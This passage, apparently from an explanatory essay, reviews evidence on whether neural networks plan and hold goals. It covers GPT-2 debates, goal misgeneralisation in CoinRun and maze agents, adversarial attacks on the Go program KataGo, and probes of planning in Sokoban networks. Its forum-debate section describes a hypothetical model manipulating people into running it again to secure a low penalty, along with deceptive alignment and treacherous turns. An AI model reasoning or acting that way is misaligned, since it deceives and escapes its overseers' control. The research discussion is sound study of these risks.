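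The most skeptical of the three was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that minds need built-in structure as well as learning. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he granted that GPT-2 was remarkably fluent and kept to its topic. It continued the sentence about Athens with "Greek", but gave "Creole" for someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg. When he described two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had designed.

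Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one part of comprehension. A reader of the trophy story also keeps track of objects as events change them, which he thought GPT-2 did not do. If he was right, GPT-2 lacked a basic requirement for planning, a reliable sense of what will happen next. He did not discuss goals, but he warned about the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords and seemed to its users to understand them. People can mistakenly attribute intentions to a program in the same way.

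Marcus showed that GPT-2 was unreliable, but his examples were weaker evidence about the limits of what a system can learn from predicting text. In the comments on *Implications of GPT-2*, a 2019 forum post, one commenter was fairly sure that GPT-2 could not reliably find the median of five small numbers. Another later pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's larger 2020 model, could do some arithmetic without being specifically trained on it. Both models had the same training objective, so GPT-2's failures were at least partly due to its smaller size.

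### Why inconsistency is weak evidence of incompetence

Marcus also complained that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next, which is partly because the program draws each word at random from the network's probabilities. If a network gives one answer a 70% probability and a contradictory one 30%, two separate attempts will disagree 42% of the time, even if those percentages exactly match what people write. Radford and colleagues found that the probabilities were still informative. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of the factual questions correctly overall, but 63.1% of the 1% it was most confident about.

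*Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a forum essay, notes that GPT-2 wrote as confidently about things it hardly knew as about things it knew well, though its probabilities often reflected the difference. If the prompt was full of hedging, GPT-2 kept hedging even on topics it knew well. The essay adds that GPT-2 did nothing to keep its beliefs consistent with one another.

A person who behaved this way would seem confused or dishonest, but the behavior is close to correct for a predictor of web pages, because the pages come from millions of people who disagree. One early user of GPT-3 found that its performance depended on the imagined writer. The model sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for a programming language. It had the ability in both cases, but the plain description was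 less likely to bring it out.

So the inconsistencies show that GPT-2 was not a coherent agent, because its output took on whatever outlook the prompt suggested. They don't measure how much it knew.

### Capability without a goal

Some people saw this as good news. *Implications of GPT-2*, by the pseudonymous Gurkenglas, called such models a possible source of superintelligence "that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", meaning systems that choose their actions to increase some quantity in the world. Under this proposal, a much better version of GPT-2 would write one side of a conversation and a human judge would write the other. If the judge could not tell the model from a person, the model could play an AI safety researcher, who could consult further simulated researchers until together they solved the problem of making AI safe.

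A commenter objected that training might still produce a system with a goal, such as minimizing the penalty on its current prediction. Suppose a very capable system had this goal and could not tell its present situation from others like it. It might write something that caused people to run it many more times, in situations that looked identical but where its prediction was certain to score perfectly. If most situations matching its evidence were of that kind, it could expect a low penalty on its current prediction.

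Gurkenglas replied that GPT-2 had no preference for being run again. During training, its predictions had no influence on which text came next, so reasoning of this kind could only make those predictions worse, and training would remove it. The commenter then narrowed the worry to the problem of inner optimizers, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimizers, and which Gurkenglas had already granted as an exception.

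Gurkenglas made the stronger argument about GPT-2. Deceptive alignment requires a long-term goal, and training to predict fixed text does not reward having one. The exception matters more for stronger systems, because a network that becomes good enough at imitating planners may develop the ability to plan, whatever it uses that ability for.

### The aims in the text and the aims of the model

People write with purposes, and they write about people with purposes. If a butler in a detective story wants to hide a letter, knowing that helps predict what happens on the next page. Training a system to predict text can therefore teach it about goals without giving it any goals to pursue in the world.

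OpenAI's sample essay on the American Civil War shows how easily the two can be confused. The prompt began "For today's homework assignment", and GPT-2 produced a rambling essay full of loosely relevant facts. A reader commenting on Slate Star Codex said it read like the work of a high school student trying to reach a word count. Another noticed that GPT-2 was responding to the mention of homework, and a third, who worked in the area, replied that a prompt without those words would not have led it to imitate a homework essay.

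The essay looks padded because students pad essays. GPT-2 itself had no required length to meet and no teacher to satisfy. Perhaps the network represented something like "this writer is filling space", and this may even have influenced its choice of words, but the representation would have described the imagined student rather than GPT-2. Given a different opening, the same network would have written as a press officer or a politician.

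A network that has read stories about machines that conceal their plans can continue such a story, and the machine in it may wait for its chance, but that plan belongs to the character rather than the network. An experimenter could test whether a model has an aim of its own by giving it many prompts with conflicting aims, such as choosing the hero's next move and then the villain's, and looking for an aim that persists through all of them. GPT-2 showed no sign of one, although nobody at the time seems to have tested this systematically.

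How reassuring this is depends on what people do with the output. A story about a burglar can't break into anything. But if someone connects the model to a computer that runs whatever commands it writes, and a prompt leads it to write as a burglar, the computer will run the burglar's commands. The harm done in that session doesn't depend on whether the model had a goal of its own. But the character lasts only as long as its text, so it lacks the lasting goal that a treacherous turn requires.

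### From text predictors to trained agents

People did connect language models to computers, and they also changed how the models were trained. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were already using reinforcement learning to train versions of GPT-2 to produce text that human raters preferred. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, training on human ratings became a standard step in making chatbots. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had built its model R1 by rewarding a text predictor for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning and to go back over its earlier steps. During 2025, several companies released agents that could edit files, run programs and read the results. By 2026, the leading laboratories were training their strongest models on long tasks of this kind.

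This kind of training works very differently from predicting web pages. Suppose a model tries to repair a faulty program ten times, and the program passes its tests in two of those attempts. Training then makes the words in those two attempts more likely, including an early line such as "first find out where the error occurs". That line becomes more likely because of what happened after it, possibly hundreds of steps later, whereas next-word prediction would make it more likely only if people tended to write it there. Because the model reads the results of the commands it has run, its outputs also change what it observes next, as OpenAI Five's actions did.

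GPT-2 had seemed unlike an agent mainly because its predictions had no consequences and it wasn't rewarded for results. Developers deliberately changed both in later systems, because customers will pay more for a system that finishes a job than for one that describes how the job might go. The claim that text predictors are not agents was fair for GPT-2, but it was a poor guide to how people would use text predictors later.

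The more careful claim, that a system can be capable without being much of an agent, held up better. Language models first acquired broad knowledge and fluent writing, and became useful at long tasks after further training and with tools. The later systems don't show whether training on prediction alone, carried much further, would eventually have produced an agent, because their developers also trained them in other ways and gave them tools.

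These systems also leave open whether such training gives a model lasting goals. A coding reward usually arrives when the task ends, much as OpenAI Five's rewards stopped with the match, so a model can earn it without having goals that extend past the task. Researchers have since tried to measure directly how coherent recent models are. But reinforcement learning on language models began with networks that had read an enormous amount about people making and carrying out plans, just as AlphaStar started from imitation of human games, so the new agents did not have to discover goal-directed behavior from nothing.

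## What did game-playing agents do when the situation differed from training?

People found AlphaStar's oddest mistakes by going through replays. Other researchers have changed games to see what a trained agent does in a situation it has never met. Such tests, like the blocked corridor in the maze, are better than wins at showing whether an agent plans or relies on a bundle of heuristics.

A useful test changes the situation but keeps the rules that determine what each action does. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. If someone raises the paddle by a few pixels, the ball still bounces off it as before. A planner that predicts where the ball will go should need only a small adjustment, but a network that has learned to link pictures of the screen to movements may fail, because every picture is now slightly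 different.

Neither result is conclusive, because an agent that plans can misjudge a new situation, and an agent acting from habit can succeed in one by chance. Coping with several unrelated changes is better evidence of planning than coping with one.

### Changing Breakout

A DeepMind program had become famous for playing Breakout. It learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, which looked like strategy. That made the game a natural choice for testing how agents handle change. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), from the Californian AI company Vicarious, tested A3C, a later model-free method from DeepMind, on altered versions of Breakout and compared it with Vicarious's own system.

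Their system, Schema Networks, was a planner that learned local rules of cause and effect from watching the game, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick. It looked for the soonest reward that seemed reachable and worked backward to the moves that would produce it. A3C trained on the standard game for 200,000 frames, and Schema Networks trained on a smaller version for 100,000. Kansky and colleagues then tested both on the altered games without further training. Some A3C agents received only the image, and others also received information about the objects on the screen. The table gives average scores.

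| Version of the game | A3C, image only | A3C with object information | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

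In a 2018 critique of deep learning, Marcus cited these results to dispute admiring accounts of the tunnel. He argued that such a system does not know what a tunnel or a wall is and has only learned what to do in particular layouts, which amounts to a bundle of heuristics.

The experiment supports him less firmly than it seems to, because Kansky and colleagues did not report how well A3C played the standard game. If the agents with object information scored about 11 there too, raising the paddle did not lower their scores. The training was also short. Agents in a later experiment on CoinRun, another simple game, trained for 200 million steps, a thousand times as many. A3C's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 around the average of 0.6. The table clearly shows that the planner did better in every altered game, but it doesn't show how far A3C's score fell.

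Another test is more convincing because it shows what the agents had learned about the causes of reward. Schema Networks and A3C both trained on a game in which six colors of brick earned a point and two colors lost one, with the bad bricks placed at random. Kansky and colleagues then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that could aim and had learned what the colors meant should prefer the good side. Schema Networks averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference, averaging −3.8 with the image alone and 1.6 with object information. Both had trained until they stopped improving, so short training is a less plausible explanation here.

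### A Go program that lost to bad play

In Breakout, a model-free agent failed where a planner coped. The Go program KataGo is also a planner, but it failed badly. David Wu based its design on AlphaZero's, including the hand-written tree search, and it plays far better than any human in ordinary games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker started with a random network and trained by playing frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, whereas AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's replies with AlphaZero's own network. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but the attack did not use its parameters.

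An attacker that started out playing randomly would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so it first trained against an early, weak version. The researchers moved it on to stronger versions as its win rate rose, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

The first attacker the researchers trained won by exploiting the scoring rules. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Human players would remove such stones before counting, but the computer rules KataGo had trained with left them on the board. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

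The researchers repeated the training against this protected version and got a different attack, which also works under human rules. Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows how often the new attacker beat KataGo without the protection. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
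| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

### The group that KataGo misjudges

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Judging whether a group can escape capture is a basic skill, and the attack exploits a flaw in how KataGo does this.

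The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which the attacker played poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%. At move 20, the attacker began building a square of four stones that any experienced player would consider dead. From move 74, it used those stones to help surround a ring of KataGo's stones in the upper left, which took more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo did not play them, and it lost the ring and the game.

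Wang and colleagues found that KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. By comparison, AlphaGo's estimate stayed too high for only four turns in its fourth game against Lee. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to search positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still did not find the right move.

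Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare. Self-play training gives little chance to correct this, because it exposes only weaknesses the opponent can find. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that in self-play, whenever a player discovers something, "your opponent immediately uses it against you". But KataGo's opponent was a copy of itself with the same misjudgment, so it had no reason to try to surround such a group.

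The team also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. This suggests the flaw has a fairly specific location, though it doesn't explain what the network computes there.

A person can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The 14 wins in 15 games that Marcus reported were also his. He won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

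The attacker was a bad Go player. *Human games*, another page on the team's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, although the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Even so, strength at Go is clearly not a single quantity, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker.

The attack also occasionally beat other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player attributed the low rates to the attacker having memorized particular sequences for setting up the ring. People use the idea more flexibly and have beaten several other top programs with it.

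### Attempts to repair it

Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from one, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

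Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others, training new attackers against each one.

| Defense | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (version of December 2023) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| The same version | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 visits |
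| Training on more ring positions (version of May 2024) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| The same program | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 visits |
| A different type of network | Ring | 78% | 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it would need to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and the exchange would not help KataGo even without the rule.

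In each round of the nine-round defense, the researchers trained an attacker and then trained the program to resist it. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to those attackers. But a separate attacker that used less than 5% as much computation beat it in most games at 512 visits. That attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defense made attacks harder.

The third defense tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods. Such a network might judge groups by local clues and miss that a large group forms a ring. The researchers trained a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, to about top human strength. It had the same weakness and misjudged rings even on small boards.

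After ruling out the convolutional network as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play. They and Wang's team suggested training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, had also blamed convolution but withdrew the idea. He proposed that the attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves away for the network to detect.

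*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the original attack, described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with a bug or two that more training could fix, or it might have so many errors that someone can always find another. The later results fall in between. Nearly all the reliable attacks use a ring, so the errors are not random. But the size of the ring and the stones inside it vary, and training on some variations did not protect KataGo against others, although people find them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize many particular rings without learning the general concept.

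The newest version Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the current version has the same weakness. The program remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one after starting each game with a two-stone advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. In the deciding game, Shin concentrated on territory and avoided fights, a very different approach from the long encirclement of the ring attack.

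Shin said that KataGo may be "too perfect", since it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This may be because its search assumes an opponent as good as itself, who would punish a risky move. It may therefore undervalue moves that a human would probably answer badly.

### Competent play toward the wrong place

The Breakout agents played poorly when the game was changed, and KataGo misjudged positions in unusual games. The agents that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* were still skilled in new situations, but they went to the wrong place.

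In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates many different levels, so memorizing one sequence of moves does not work. During training, the agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

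*CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent still got many coins because a coin is often in the agent's path. The small difference between the two agents may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward matched what the designers wanted. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points, and the agent learned to go right, which was probably easier. This was the red-door problem that Hubinger and colleagues had described, observed in a real network.

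Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed the moved coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the original result and then spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. Agents trained this way could find coins anywhere. The Breakout agents had trained on only one layout, so more varied training might have helped them too.

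In normal levels, the original agent's behavior fit the goals "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to tell them apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it to the right every time. But training had also produced a second output, an estimate of future reward, which was highest just before the wall and did not change noticeably when the coin was present. So the part that chose moves and the part that estimated their value had learned different substitutes for the coin. A system with a single goal guiding everything it did would not be split in this way.

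Similar results appeared in mazes, where the agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When it was moved, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region near the corner during training did not remove the habit, which weakened only when the region was quite large. Another agent was trained to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about color than shape.

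In a later study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a network trained with the cheese near the upper right corner of the maze. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They described it as pursuing several goals that varied with context, which complicates the claim that a maze agent has one wrong goal. They also found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and they could partly steer the mouse it controlled to other places by changing the activity in those parts.

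Neither a loose bundle of heuristics nor a planner with one goal describes these agents well. A bundle of heuristics should have broken down in unfamiliar levels, but the agents navigated them successfully. A planner with one goal would not have run right while its own estimates favored stopping at the wall, or switched between heading for the cheese and heading for the corner as the layout changed. "Goal" may be the wrong word for something as simple as a tendency to go right, combined with good reflexes for jumping.

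Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether behavior is goal-directed. They compare how probable an observed path would be if it came from an agent with some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a device with arbitrary fixed responses. In a simple grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere.

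The grid results show that the definition works on clear cases, since the researchers knew in advance what had generated each path. They do not show that the CoinRun agent searched through possible futures. A system with a fixed habit of heading for one corner would count as an agent on this measure, because a goal predicts its path better than arbitrary responses do. The researchers say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

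### Do people fail in the same way?

One could reply that these failures show very little about planning, since people also fall for rare tricks. A reader commenting on Marcus's post about KataGo's defeats pointed out that AlphaGo had exposed blind spots in human players, who had only ever played each other. The attackers could also run KataGo's network on any position and play it as often as they liked, while it learned nothing from losing. Nobody has that advantage over a human champion. A champion who forgot every game might also keep losing to the same pattern.

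The reply is right about planning in KataGo's case. The program has a planning procedure but still lost because its search relied on a network that misjudged the position. More search helped somewhat, as expected of a planner with a faulty estimate. Someone who saw only the lost games might have wrongly concluded that KataGo did not look ahead.

But the ring does not fool everyone. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and KataGo fails this standard. The standard is one-sided, since humans constantly make blunders that KataGo would avoid. It measures how much a program's understanding differs from ours, which matters a great deal for trusting the program, but it does not test whether the program plans.

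The reply is a much weaker defense of A3C, because nobody searched through millions of games for a way to confuse it. Kansky and colleagues made changes that a person would adapt to easily, and A3C did poorly on all of them.

In CoinRun, a person who had never heard of coins, and who had scored only at the far right of each level, could reasonably keep running right, as the agent did. Most people would pick up the coin because they know from other games that coins are valuable. The agent had only its training levels, which did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the far right, so its choice was not evidence of poor reasoning.

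People also learn from surprises, but most of these tests did not let the agents do so. Shin lost his first game to KataGo and won the next two. KataGo's network does not change between games, and Tseng and colleagues suggest updating such programs while an opponent is looking for weaknesses. *CoinRun* tested a similar idea with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, this agent turned back and collected the coin.

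## Can a network with no built-in search learn to plan?

A network's behavior in changed games can make it seem better or worse at planning than it is, so researchers have also looked inside networks. They have done this most thoroughly with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its designers gave it no search procedure or model of the game, and it learned by trial and error. There is strong evidence that it learned to plan.

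### Sokoban and extra time to compute

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box on the nearest target may block the only corridor to another. A player who puts each box on whichever target is easiest will often make the puzzle unsolvable. A program generates huge numbers of these puzzles, called levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing solutions.

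In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network updates it three times before every move. The researchers compared it with other networks, including some designed with structures suited to planning.

| Type of network | Test levels solved after a billion training steps |
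|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' network | 99% |
| Deep network without memory | 96% |
| I2A, which simulates possible moves before acting | 84% |
| Recurrent network whose memory has no spatial layout | 74% |
| ATreeC, which has the structure of a search tree | 57% |

These scores don't show that the best network planned, and the 96% for a network without memory suggests that most of the levels were fairly easy. A second test is more informative. The researchers made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave the network more time to compute but no new information, because the board stayed the same. The agent's results improved by about 5% on a harder set of levels, which included only those that a smaller network, with its memory wiped at every step, had failed to solve in ten attempts. The recurrent network without a spatial layout did not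 improve.

If the network only had a ready-made response to each picture, it should not play better when the same picture stays on the screen for longer. The network also handled more boxes than it had trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 34% in an earlier study of I2A.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects, such as improving with extra time to compute, rather than by what happened inside the network. But a complicated set of heuristics might also improve with extra time, so researchers still had to find a plan inside the network to show that it was planning.

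### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design. They looked for information about the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. For many squares, the agent would never do either.

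Each layer of the network's memory holds 32 numbers for a square. For each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), a probe multiplied those numbers by fixed weights and added them up. With only 160 weights, a probe was too simple to solve the puzzle by itself. As a control, which Raiman and colleagues had not run on OpenAI Five, the researchers trained other probes on the picture of the board. The probes trained on the memory did far better. The control isn't perfect, because a simple probe that gets only one square of the picture, or a small patch, has little chance of working out a route.

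The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Early in a level, the paths changed from one memory update to the next. In one example, the network replaced a short route for a box with a longer one because something blocked the short one. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

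This could still be a forecast that has no influence on the agent, so the researchers also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. Adding a probe's weights for an answer such as "right" to the 32 numbers in the network's memory at a square makes the network represent "right" there. They added the weights for "never" at squares on the short route and the weights for a move at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The researchers ran each kind of intervention on 200 levels and, as a control, added random vectors of similar size.

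| What the researchers changed | Layer of the network | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random changes succeeded about 30% of the time in most cases, so the 56% success rate for box routes in the first layer is less impressive than it looks. In the third layer, the difference from the control is too large to explain as general disruption, and the decoded plan changed along with the behavior.

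The plan also appeared at the right time in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode the plan well.

### Why a good prediction is not enough

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested interventions on harder, standard levels, where the agent can't just take a short or long path to the same result. They trained several probes, used each one to change the network's memory, and measured how often the agent's action changed as intended. Each probe's prediction score, from 0 to 100, combines how often its positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

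| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Interventions that worked, on average | Best of the possible alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

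The probe for the next box predicted quite well, but changing the activations it read had almost no effect on the agent. The network contained the information but mostly did not use it in that form to choose its moves. Someone with only the prediction scores could have mistaken that information for an important part of the plan, which is a good reason to be cautious about the probes of OpenAI Five.

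Interventions on box directions often failed when the new direction would have left a box stuck, so the last column counts a case as a success if at least one alternative direction worked without trapping the box. In most cases, when the researchers stopped intervening, the network replaced the poor plan with a better one and the agent followed it.

### A long plan, and pacing to improve it

The box probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That is a long time in Sokoban, where half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that letting the agent stand still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and that its plan became longer and more accurate during those steps. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, its usual mistake without it had been to put the first box on a target about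 four steps too early.

The agent had also learned to get this time on its own. It sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box. It lost 0.1 points for each step and earned 10 for solving a level, so four steps of pacing, which lost 0.4 points, raised its expected score if they increased the chance of solving the level by more than about four percentage points.

Several tests support this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan was worse at the start of a circle than at ordinary steps at the same point in other levels, with a score of 51 compared with 68, and that it improved about 60% faster during a circle. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of its early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent made identical moves for at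 least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. A few of the circles were probably accidents.

Delaying an irreversible action until the plan is better sounds a little like the waiting in Bostrom's story, but the agent did not need to compare acting now with waiting. Training could have taught it to walk about whenever its plan was incomplete, because that earned more points.

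### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) went beyond probes and worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Moves in roughly the next ten steps and later moves have separate channels, so the network can represent two boxes passing through the same square at different times.

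To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in the 59 plan channels lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%, and erasing it in the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased it in a random 37 of the plan channels, which lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan in four overlapping stages:

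1. It detects the boxes, the targets and the agent, and raises the numbers on nearby squares in the matching channels. This creates short pieces of path.
2. It extends each piece one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. It extends straight paths more strongly than it turns corners, so it mostly turns when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that has hit a wall and weaken it, which lets an alternative grow.
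4. Where several directions compete on one square, each suppresses the others, and the strongest usually wins.

The researchers tested the third stage on a large level where the path growing back from the target at first went up, turned right and hit a wall. Normally, the negative numbers spread back to the fork, and the network tried the other branch and solved the level. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and tried to connect the path through the wall. They tested the fourth stage on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the network's connections between competing directions, both routes stayed active.

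This procedure also explains an earlier failure. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that the agent, which was trained on 10 by 10 levels, could solve zig-zag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, however long it had to compute. The numbers that represent a path shrink as the path gets longer, and training had made the weights only large enough for small boards. When the 2025 study multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zags of up to 25 by 25. Like KataGo, the agent planned but still failed in an unfamiliar situation.

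Each step of the procedure is a simple local rule, such as "if the path goes right here, continue it one square to the right", which on its own looks like a heuristic. Together the rules amount to planning because the network applies them to every square, keeps the results in memory, and lets later parts of a path affect the choice at its start. So the line between a planner and a bundle of heuristics is less sharp than the dispute over AlphaStar suggested.

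Taufeeque and colleagues go further, claiming that the network is the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, because it plans internally and the strength of a path works like an estimate of its value. They point out that this value differs from the training reward, which took off points for every step. The network doesn't represent the length of a path. Short routes normally win because they connect first. When the researchers started the network with two unfinished paths, each two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one.

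Whether this fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as an objective represented inside the network. The network clearly generates competing pieces of path and discards those that fail. But the 2024 study looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. The evidence for planning is much stronger than the evidence for an internal objective. The account of how the network plans is also incomplete, because it does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, and small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change which plan the agent follows.

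### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban networks are small, and their memory has the same layout as the board, which may make planning unusually easy to learn. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a much larger network of a different kind in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that works like AlphaZero. They removed its search and kept only the network that suggests moves, which has 109 million parameters and had learned to imitate the search's results.

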